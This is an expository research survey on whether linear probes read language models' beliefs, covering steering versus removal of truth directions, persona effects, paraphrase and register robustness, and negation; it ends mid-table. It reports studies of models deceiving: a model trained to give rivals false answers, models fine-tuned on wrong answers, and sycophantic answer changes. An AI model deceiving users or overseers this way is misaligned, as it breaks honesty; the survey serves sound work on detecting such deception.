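Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about both cities and plants meets this criterion only if it points towards truth for both. Otherwise, a researcher with a statement about a new subject wouldn't know which way to read the direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in between. Linear probes transferred well across five basic types of truth and to most existing tests of honesty. Their AUROC fell to about 0.55 when models changed their answers to match a user's stated beliefs,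 and when the user expected false claims, so that a true one counted as a lie. Yet a single probe trained on all these kinds of statement performed well, so a general direction may exist even though probes trained on narrower sets miss it.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it concerns what people can do with a representation as well as what the model does. Which representations meet it may change as methods improve. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probes worked at later layers for logically complex sentences than for simple ones. If researchers had a rule that predicted the right layer for any sentence, probing by that rule would count as a uniform method.

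The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation as it would on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when it is raining. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella. A false belief would worsen its advice in the same way, so the representation meets the criterion.

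*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a failing case in which a model always gave "rivals" false answers after reward training. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but adding the probe's direction to the activations produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of four strengths. The largest addition was under 9% of the activation's typical size, so a larger one might still have an effect.

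Testing whether a model uses a signal as a belief is difficult because the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour. Accurate beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two models write different things.

### A probe for popular opinion

A harder test for the criteria is a probe that has learned to detect whether most people would say a statement, rather than whether it is true. This probe agrees with a truth probe on every easy statement.

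Accuracy on easy statements can't show whether a probe detects the model's own view. Popular misconceptions are of limited help because a high reading is ambiguous. If many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the probe gives that claim a high reading, the probe may be detecting popular opinion, or the model may share the mistake. Specialist facts make a better test because most people have no view on them, such as whether pentobarbital treats insomnia. If a model answers pharmacology questions well but the probe stays near 0.5 on them, the probe is probably missing the model's own view.

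Coherence exposes the probe only in some circumstances. Suppose three people have these opinions about two claims, A and B:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts A and accepts B but rejects their combination, so a probe for majority opinion would be incoherent here. This conflict never arises on easy statements, because if 99% of people accept each claim, at least 98% accept both. A probe that measured the share of people who agree would be coherent on all statements, because the shares in any group of consistent people obey the rules of probability, as the 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 in the table do. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly list "believed by most Westerners" among the structures that coherence does not rule out.

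A signal for popular opinion can be uniform across the many subjects on which people have opinions. A model can also use such a signal, because popular opinion helps predict human writing. To distinguish it from a belief, a researcher can choose tasks in which popular opinion shouldn't matter. For example, the researcher could strengthen the signal for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and ask the model what most people think the capital is, and which city to fly to for a meeting at the Australian parliament. If only the first answer changes, the signal represents popular opinion. If the travel advice changes too, the model is treating popular opinion as fact. The signal could then reasonably be called a belief, because a person who believes whatever the neighbours say still has beliefs.

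### The criteria in real models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. They trained linear probes on single attention heads and on the residual stream, the activation that each layer reads and adjusts. Large models did well on accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model ran, known as steering, reliably changed its behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Truth directions were consistent across domains when the training data were diverse, which fits the finding that one probe can cover many kinds of truth if it is trained on all of them. Coherence was only moderate. Individual heads gave the most encouraging results.

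Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. But the moderate coherence is a serious qualification for anyone who wants to know what a model believes about a claim regardless of its wording, because a signal can be accurate and steerable and still change when the claim is reworded.

The result on use also depends on steering, and a different test gives a different result. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed between 41% and 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". On their own, these findings suggest that the models adopted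 the scholar's beliefs and answered from them.

Ghosh then removed the truth directions. For a direction d of length 1, the usual way to remove it from an activation h is to subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

In the two-number example from the previous section, truth added (4, 3) to the activation, or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. The true statement about Surat had the activation (10, 4), and the false one about Palembang had (6, 1). Removing this direction changes both activations to (1.68, −2.24), so it is then impossible to tell from the activation which statement was true.

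Removing these directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. It should have cancelled most of the effect if the scholar's answers depended on them. For instance, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would still leave the share at about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. That probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

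### Why steering can work when removal does little

The two results are compatible if the answer depends on both the truth direction and something else. In the invented example below, the model adds two contributions and answers "true" when the total is positive. The statement is one of the scholar's falsehoods.

| Condition | Truth direction | Other route | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
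| No persona | −1 | −6 | −7 | false |
| No persona, direction removed | 0 | −6 | −6 | false |
| Persona | 1 | 7 | 8 | true |
| Persona, direction removed | 0 | 7 | 7 | true |
| Persona, steered by −10 | −9 | 7 | −2 | false |

The persona raises the total by 15 points. Removing the truth direction reduces that increase only to 13 points, which cancels about 13% of the effect. Steering can still reverse the answer because the researcher pushes the truth direction by 10, while the persona moved it by only 2. A probe would also track the persona well in this model, since both contributions to the total rise together. Steering therefore tests whether the direction can change the answer, but removal is needed to measure how much the answer ordinarily depends on it.

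Steering strongly along a direction can also have effects that have little to do with what the direction normally represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the strength at which it is added. Two other vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimized the vectors to produce these effects, so ordinary truth directions may be less prone to them. Still, if steering along a direction makes a model call false statements true, that alone is weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent truth.

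Removal also has weaknesses. A model may hold the same information in several places, or in a form that linear probes can't find, in which case removing one direction leaves the rest intact. Ghosh is fairly confident of the persona's effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removal can also hurt performance even if the model doesn't use the direction to judge truth. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasing a direction that predicted whether medical answers were correct lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along it didn't correct the errors. The paper's explanation is that the direction is entangled with the computation that produces the answers, so erasing it disturbs that computation.

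Removing a truth direction sometimes has more effect outside role-play. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed one at a single layer and reversed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The paper also broke the activations down into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few features. Removing just 16 features, chosen because they both aligned with the probe and influenced the output, reversed the model's behaviour on 12.1% of statements. Removing the 16 that aligned most closely with the probe reversed it on only 6.8%. So the model uses part of what the probe detects, but the features that align most closely with the probe aren't the ones that affect its behaviour most.

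Ordinary training rewards a probe only for predicting labels, so it does not favor the part of a signal that the model uses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the greatest influence on later computation. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. These probes steer well partly because the method selects for influence, so their steering success is not independent evidence that the model uses the concept. Removing the probed directions while the model performs new tasks would be a fairer test.

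### Belief without an inner representation

Ghosh's result complicates the argument that a model believes what a probe can decode from it. If the probe measures belief, then the persona changes what the model believes, but the changed beliefs have little to do with its answers. If the probe instead measures something like which claims to affirm in the current context, it isn't measuring belief, at least during role-play.

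Role-play doesn't always change the probe's readings, though. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. A model fine-tuned on Darwin's persona would assert in his voice that the luminiferous aether carries light, but the probe's readings for such claims barely rose. When told that many experts disagreed, the model stayed in character and largely withdrew the claim, saying that Darwin was not a physicist. Both studies used prompting as well as fine-tuning, so the method of creating the persona doesn't by itself explain why their results differ.

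On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for a claim and feeds into reasoning and action. On this view, Ghosh's experiment is evidence that the probe's direction is not that state, though some other state could be. On a functionalist account, any state with the right causes and effects counts as a belief, whatever its form. Mendozza and Søgaard say a minimal version of functionalism fits their results.

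Dispositional accounts hold that to believe that Surat is in India is to be disposed to speak, reason and act as though it is. They don't require an identifiable inner state. Similarly, decision theorists have long inferred credences from choices. Someone who would rather get a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true thinks P is more likely. Another method is to ask people to state a credence x, then pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. People maximize their expected payment by stating their actual credence. For example, someone whose credence is 0.8 expects 84 cents from saying 0.8, 80 cents from saying 1 and 75 cents from saying 0.5.

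A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* adds that anything in the prompt can affect the response, so clever prompting alone can't separate what a model thinks from what the prompt led it to say. Herrmann and Levinstein turn to internal representations for these practical reasons, and they acknowledge that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of dispositional accounts. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Their case for examining internal representations was stronger when models did little except write replies, because agents that carry out long tasks leave a fuller record of choices to interpret.

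For a dispositionalist, removing a truth direction provides little evidence about belief unless it changes behaviour. On this view, the ease with which the model drops the Darwin persona's claim about the aether counts against its being a belief. Sturgeon and colleagues distinguish asserting a claim from defending it under challenge and from using it in further reasoning, and a model can do the first without the others. Probes can still help predict which claims will hold up, since the persona models were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. A dispositionalist can use the probe for this purpose without supposing that the belief is located in the direction it reads.

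## Whether the reading survives a paraphrase

Researchers compared models' answers across paraphrases before they did the same with probes. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, called a model consistent if its behaviour stays the same when the wording of an input changes but the meaning doesn't. They assembled ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations. Two patterns for the relation between a city and its country might produce "Surat is located in ___" and "Surat is a city in ___". A model is consistent about Surat if it fills both blanks with the same word, even a wrong one. All the models they tested had poor consistency, though it varied widely between relations.

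The measure works only if a question has a single right answer. ParaRel therefore measures consistency only for relations that have one, and researchers usually make the model choose from a fixed list of candidates, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains.

Hase and colleagues adopted the measure as a test of belief. Their figure of just under 70% comes from one collection of questions, with pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" On another collection, made from a database of facts about people, consistency was 25.8%, but this may understate the model's consistency because some questions have several correct answers. One item asks for an award that Mary Good received, and the correct answers include the Garvan-Olin Medal and the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame. A model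 that named one of these for the first wording and the other for the second would be counted as inconsistent even though both answers were correct.

Consistency was also higher on the first collection when the model's original answer was right (91.8%) than when it was wrong (61.4%). So part of the inconsistency comes from questions on which the model had no settled answer. When Hase and colleagues edited a model's weights to correct its wrong answers, consistency on those questions rose from 61.4% to 94.5%.

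Paraphrases still cause errors in newer models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but expose errors, using only the small model Qwen2.5-3B as its target. The paraphrases also caused errors in other models, including larger ones. Larger models failed less often on any single paraphrase, but they still answered many questions wrong in at least one wording. The experiment counts only questions that a model first answered correctly, so some failures may be on questions it first got right by luck.

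### Measuring the stability of a reading

A probe returns a number, so its stability has more than one aspect. Suppose a researcher writes k wordings of one claim and the probe gives them the readings r₁ to rₖ, of which a are above 0.5. Three quantities describe the result:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

spread = the square root of the average of (rᵢ − mean)²

disagreement = a(k − a) / [k(k − 1) / 2]

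The disagreement is the share of pairs that fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Its numerator counts those pairs, and its denominator counts all pairs. Here are two invented claims with five wordings each:

| | Readings | Mean | Spread | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 of 10 |
| Claim B | 0.95, 0.31, 0.72, 0.44, 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 6 of 10 |

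Three of claim B's five readings are above 0.5 and two are below, so 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of wordings conflict. That is the maximum for five wordings, so the verdict on claim B is as unstable as it could be. A researcher who looked only at the means would miss this and conclude that the model accepts both claims, since both means are above 0.5. Claim B's mean of 0.66 also shouldn't be taken as the model's credence in the claim, since only one of the five readings is close to it.

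Two readings with a small spread can disagree, while two with a larger spread agree. With a cutoff of 0.5, readings of 0.49 and 0.51 disagree although they are almost equal, while 0.55 and 0.99 agree although the first is barely above the cutoff and the second is nearly certain.

AUROC can't replace either measure, because it is computed over a whole set of claims in one wording. Suppose a probe wrongly gives a low reading to a claim about Surat's location in one wording and to a claim about Riga's in another. Its AUROC may be the same for both wordings, although its readings of those two claims have reversed.

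### Why a constant probe looks perfect

A probe that returns 0.9 for every sentence has a spread of 0 and no disagreement across paraphrases, but it doesn't distinguish between claims. To detect this, a researcher can compare pairs of paraphrases with pairs of sentences that make different claims. If a share p of all readings is above 0.5, two readings drawn at random fall on opposite sides of 0.5 with probability 2p(1 − p). The rate of disagreement among paraphrases divided by this probability is 0 if wording makes no difference to the verdict, and about 1 if paraphrases disagree as often as unrelated sentences.

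A probe that ignores its input and returns "true" at random 90% of the time will give two paraphrases the same verdict 82% of the time. This agreement isn't evidence of stability, because the probe gives two unrelated sentences the same verdict just as often. The disagreement rate is 18% in both cases, so the ratio of the paraphrase rate to the unrelated-sentence rate is 1. For a probe that always returns the same verdict, both rates are 0 and the ratio is undefined, which is appropriate because such a probe provides no evidence about stability.

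The ratio is also the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from wording rather than from differences between claims. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) uses this share to interpret models' answers. A more accurate model answers paraphrases more consistently because more of its answers are correct, so the paper plots consistency against accuracy. Training on more data raised both.

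Real models can also give stable answers without knowledge. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven models which of four kinds of causal relation a sentence from a medical abstract described. Accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, where guessing gives 25%. But on 60% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, the wrong answer was mostly the same across paraphrases. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suspect that those questions are ambiguous. A model that favors one option whatever the question could produce the same result, and comparing its answers to different questions would reveal this. The answers were also less consistent than they looked, because in all but one model the probabilities of the options correlated only weakly between paraphrases.

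Cho and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a probe by putting phrases such as "Simply put" in front of correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions. In Qwen2-7B, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of the same answer, and AUROC fell by 7.2% on the new versions. A constant probe would fail this test because its output has no variance of either kind. However, the test is easy because the added phrases leave the answer's own words unchanged. The researchers also measured variance along directions chosen to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which favours a high ratio.

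### Failed transfer and degraded representation

When a probe does worse on reworded statements, the fault may lie with the probe or with the model's representation. Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, and that true statements average (7, 4) and false ones (3, 1). The difference-of-means probe then computes 4 times the first number plus 3 times the second, minus 27.5. A new wording could change the activations in several ways:

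| Effect of the new wording | True average | False average | Old probe's scores | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 4) | (3, 1) | 12.5 and −12.5 | works |
| Both averages shift | (1, 4) | (−3, 1) | −11.5 and −36.5 | works |
| The truth direction turns | (3.5, 4.5) | (6.5, 0.5) | 0 and 0 | works |
| The gap shrinks | (5.2, 2.65) | (4.8, 2.35) | 1.25 and −1.25 | mostly fails |

After the shift, true statements still score higher than false ones, so AUROC stays the same, but the probe now labels nearly everything false. After the turn, the old probe can't separate true statements from false ones, though a probe trained on the new wording can. The model's own representation has degraded only in the last row. There, no new direction can separate the two groups well if individual statements vary around their averages as much as before.

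A probe trained on the original wording can't distinguish the last two rows, because its AUROC falls on the new wording in both. Training and testing a new probe on the new wording can distinguish them, but its success doesn't show that the model has one belief behind all the wordings. Each wording could have its own truth direction, and the representation would then fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion unless some rule predicted the right direction for each.

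### Typos, word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained their probes on reworded statements for this reason. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four main datasets were Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, plus questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA paired with candidate answers. They compared a linear probe, Azaria and Mitchell's network, and P(True).

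They added between one and five typos to some versions of the statements. In others, they inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25 characters, or as often as every 5. They also rewrote the statements in the word order of the film character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have", and used machine translation to put them into French and Spanish.

To compare such different changes, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

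perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The OLMo models' training text is public, so the researchers could check perplexity against it directly. Statements made of sequences that were common in that text had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

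In Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the true and false sentences, and all three declined as perplexity rose. The same happened on the other datasets. Haller and colleagues summarized each decline by the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative number means a faster decline. These are some of the slopes for Azaria and Mitchell's network:

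| Model | True and false sentences | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |

The largest model has the steepest slopes, but this may be partly because the slopes are measured against perplexity. A larger model predicts text better, so the same typo may raise its perplexity less, and an equal loss of AUROC then gives a steeper slope. With P(True), the 70-billion-parameter model declined more slowly than the 8-billion-parameter one on the true and false sentences.

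The flat slopes of the Gemma models are also hard to interpret, because a probe that starts near chance can't decline much. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their size comparison for this reason, since its AUROC on the original sentences was only 0.59. Gemma-3-4B's linear probe had a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, as would a probe that had learned nothing. The same problem affects comparisons between topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, virology had the flattest slope of any MMLU topic at −0.05, but it started at 0.59, whereas marketing started at 0.91 and had a slope of −0.79.

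The model's ignorance doesn't seem to explain the decline. For the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in their original wording, Haller and colleagues found a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. But the model may have got the altered versions wrong, in which case its representation and its answers would have degraded together.

Translation left perplexity about the same but lowered AUROC more than the other changes would predict, so unfamiliar text is not the only thing that weakens the separation between true and false statements.

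Retraining does not address the choice of layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked at later layers for logically complex sentences, and a model may likewise need extra layers to work out a misspelled word. The separation could therefore be weak at the chosen layer and strong a few layers later.

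### Whether the altered sentences keep their meaning

Inserting a semicolon after every fifth character turns the sentence about Surat into "The c;ity o;f Sur;at is; loca;ted i;n Ind;ia." A patient reader can still understand it. Typos are riskier, because changing one letter turns "Iraq" into "Iran" and makes the true sentence "The city of Mosul is located in Iraq" false. Machine translation can make similar mistakes with names and technical terms.

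Such errors limit the AUROC any probe could reach. If the changes reversed the truth of a tenth of the sentences in each group, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.9 against the old labels. A single typo will rarely reverse a sentence's truth, but five in a short sentence could easily damage the one word the claim depends on. Part of the decline at high perplexity may therefore come from wrong labels.

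The model may fail to recover the meaning of garbled text even when a careful reader could, so a drop in AUROC on such text may reflect a failure to read the claim. Similarly, a person who can't make out a garbled sentence won't agree with it, but may still have a stable opinion on the matter. Yoda's word order is a fairer test because it keeps every word intact, and AUROC still fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that real users are unlikely to write with punctuation noise. They would have preferred rare but natural phrasings, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

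### A large drop with no baseline

The largest drop comes from a probe with a different purpose. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers, then trained a probe to tell which version an activation came from. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every model, but it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

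Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased. But Zolfaghari reports no AUROC for the same 106 questions in their original wording, so the drop could come from the questions being new. This is less likely because, in the main experiment, AUROC fell by at most 0.019 when all examples of a question were kept on the same side of the split. That result may not apply to the paraphrase test, though, because the fine-tuned models there may have had different settings from those in the main experiment after the original computing environment was lost.

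The results also raise doubts that wording is the cause. Zolfaghari used three degrees of paraphrase: replacing words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. If wording were the cause, replacing a few words should usually lower the AUROC less than restructuring the sentence. Yet for every model, the three AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other. Something common to all three conditions, such as a difference in the fine-tuned models, would explain this more easily.

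The probe also separates two models rather than true and false claims. In a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could still separate them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning itself changes the activations detectably. Zolfaghari found that the direction of this change mostly differs from the honesty direction, but the original probe may still have relied on it to some extent. Even a properly controlled drop would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model's reading of one claim is stable.

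### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used more natural rewordings. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each pair in four registers (styles of language suited to a setting): textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet user. A textbook question about the "most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure" became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in a clinical note.

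The rewriter tended to correct wrong answers unless its instructions included an example of a wrong answer left wrong. Two other models then checked whether each wrong answer had kept its content. At the stricter of two cutoffs, one flagged 40% of the wrong answers in the test questions and the other flagged only one. But removing the flagged items never changed the average result by more than 0.0023, so unfaithful rewriting probably doesn't explain the findings.

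The researchers trained linear probes on 400 questions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on the other 100 questions in every register. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, both for a probe trained on textbook wording and for one trained on the register in question:

| Register | Perplexity | Trained on textbook wording | Trained on the same register |
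|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Casual | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

The textbook probe started only 0.28 above chance and lost an average of 0.095 in the three other registers. It therefore lost about a third of its advantage over guessing on average, and more than half in clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues are generous in describing the truth direction as largely robust to register.

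The last column helps separate failed transfer from degraded representation. For patients' wording, a retrained probe does as well as the textbook probe did on textbooks, so the loss came from the textbook probe. For clinical notes, retraining recovers only about a third of the loss. The rest could come from a weaker representation or from shorthand that leaves out information the model needs. The test has only 100 questions, so these estimates are rough.

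On clinical notes, the simpler difference-of-means probe scored 0.07 higher on average than the logistic probe, which may have fitted the textbook style too closely. P(True), which is measured by asking the model, lost 0.063 across registers, slightly less than either probe. In the two larger models, it was about as accurate as the logistic probe. In Haller and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, P(True) declined faster than the probes on true and false sentences.

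#### Rankings survive, but readings move

The readings can shift a lot between wordings, which AUROC doesn't measure. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 in textbook wording, 0.97 in patients' wording, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in casual wording. This resembles the invented example, where the scores change level but keep their order. A right answer could get a reading of 0.9 in textbook wording and 0.2 in casual wording and be on the correct side of the best cutoff both times, even though the measures of paraphrase stability would count those two readings as disagreeing.

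Calibrating the probe separately for each register would repair the readings if the researcher knows the register and has labelled examples of it. In ordinary conversation, registers mix and nobody labels them, so training on all four at once is more practical. This raised AUROC on the three non-textbook registers by an average of 0.061 at a fixed layer and lowered it on textbook wording by at most 0.033.

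#### Changing the collection of questions

The textbook probe did much worse on some other question sets. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, where it came close to guessing. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA but kept the answers, and AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559, so the format wasn't the reason. AUROC fell by only 0.031 on new medical specialties within MedQA. They suspect, by elimination, that MedMCQA's wrong answers are constructed differently.

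The researchers chose layers in a way that makes a change of register look less harmful than a change of collection. For each register, they used whichever layer gave the best result on the test questions, but for the new collections they kept the layer that was best for textbook wording. When they also chose the layer for the registers by textbook results alone, the average loss rose to 0.160, which is more than the loss on MMLU but less than the loss on MedMCQA.

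Answer length may also explain part of the probe's success across registers and part of its failure on MedMCQA. Sonnet tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions. This cue survives a change of register because Sonnet wrote every version. On the original MedMCQA answers, the same classifier reached only 0.52, close to chance. When Sonnet rewrote MedMCQA's answers as well as its questions, the textbook probe's AUROC recovered to 0.727.

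Length can't be the whole explanation. Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where word count was also nearly useless, still averaged 0.653. The researchers also collected 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, and used doctors' replies to make right and wrong answers of almost equal length. On these, the textbook probe reached 0.695 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 in Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 in the two smaller models. Some of the signal therefore survives real patients' writing, at least in the larger models.

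Mishra and colleagues also examined the most confident errors in Llama-3-8B by hand and found that the probe rejected several correct answers that contained "not".

### What would reconcile the results

Mishra and colleagues present their findings as a limit on Haller and colleagues' conclusion, but the two sets of results agree in one respect. The registers with higher perplexity also had larger losses, in the same order. Four registers are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the idea that truth becomes harder to read as text becomes less familiar. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large a loss counts as brittle. The two studies' numbers can't settle that, because they used different material and started from very different AUROCs.

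A better comparison would use the same model and claims for every wording. People would check that each paraphrase keeps the claim's meaning. The paraphrases would range from light rewording to rare but natural phrasings, with typos as a separate condition. Researchers would train one probe on the original wording, one on each new wording and one on a mixture, then test every probe on the same held-out claims, including in their original wording. They would choose layers without using the test claims, and allow the retrained probes a different layer for each wording. They would also match true and false sentences for length. Besides AUROC, they would report each claim's spread and disagreement across wordings, and compare both with the disagreement between unrelated claims.

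The researchers should also ask the model about each claim in every wording. Suppose the probe's reading for the claim that Surat is in India falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in a new wording. If the model now also denies the claim, the wording has affected more than the probe, and either the model has misread the sentence or its view depends on the wording. If the model still answers correctly, the researchers should retrain the probe. If a retrained probe finds the truth in the model's activations, the old probe was using the wrong direction. If no retrained probe can find it at any layer, the model must be using information that these probes can't detect.

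## Whether the reading follows negation and other logical changes

Negation is a sharper test than paraphrase because the reading should reverse rather than stay the same. A probe that detects only that a sentence is about Indian cities, or that it resembles familiar text, will give similar readings for "The city of Surat is located in India" and "The city of Surat is not located in India", so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

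For credences the requirement is exact:

credence in a claim + credence in its negation = 1

Suppose a calibrated probe gives 0.9 to the sentence about Surat and 0.7 to its negation, a total of 1.6. A person with these credences would think 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Surat is in India, and 70 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it isn't. Buying both would cost $1.60 and return $1, wherever Surat is. Totals below 1 also lead to a certain loss. With credences of 0.4 and 0.3, the person would sell both tickets for 70 cents and then owe $1.

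A probe's readings for a claim and its negation can total 1 even if the probe doesn't detect truth, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for CCS. For example, a probe could give 0 to every sentence containing "not" and 1 to every other sentence. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the true sentence in each pair gets the higher reading. They should first confirm that the two sentences contradict each other, because adding "not" doesn't always negate the whole claim. "Some Indian cities are on the coast" and "Some Indian cities are not on the coast" are both true, so a probe can correctly give each of them 0.95.

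### Early probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the 60-layer LLaMA-30B. They trained it on affirmative statements about other topics, then tested it on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a further test, they added some negated statements to the training data.

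| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes scored 37% to 41% on negated facts, which suggests that they partly ignored the word "not". A probe that ignored it completely would be wrong on a negation whenever it was right on the original, so it would score about 18%. A probe that called every sentence with "not" false would score about 50%.

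Adding negations to the training data helped less than one might expect, but the data included only 550 of them, all about companies, alongside more than 16,000 affirmative statements. A probe could do well in training while getting most of the negations wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes, which need no labels, on pairs of statements and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average reading was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones. These sum to almost exactly 1, but the probe had only learned to detect "not". Subtracting the average activation of each group, affirmative and negated, should have hidden the word. However, these probes had a hidden layer, so they could use differences between the groups that remained after the averages matched.

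### Measuring contradictions without labels

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed two measures of whether a CCS probe respects opposites. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In other pairs, one statement was the negation of the other. They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, so the probe gives four scores per pair. Their contradiction index is

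p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other measure, polar consistency, compares scores that ought to match: "safe, Yes" with "harmful, No", and "safe, No" with "harmful, Yes". It averages the squared differences, and turns negative if the two "Yes" scores favour one statement while the two "No" scores favour the other. (A higher "No" score counts against a statement.) These are three of their simulated examples:

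| | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | Contradiction index | Polar consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
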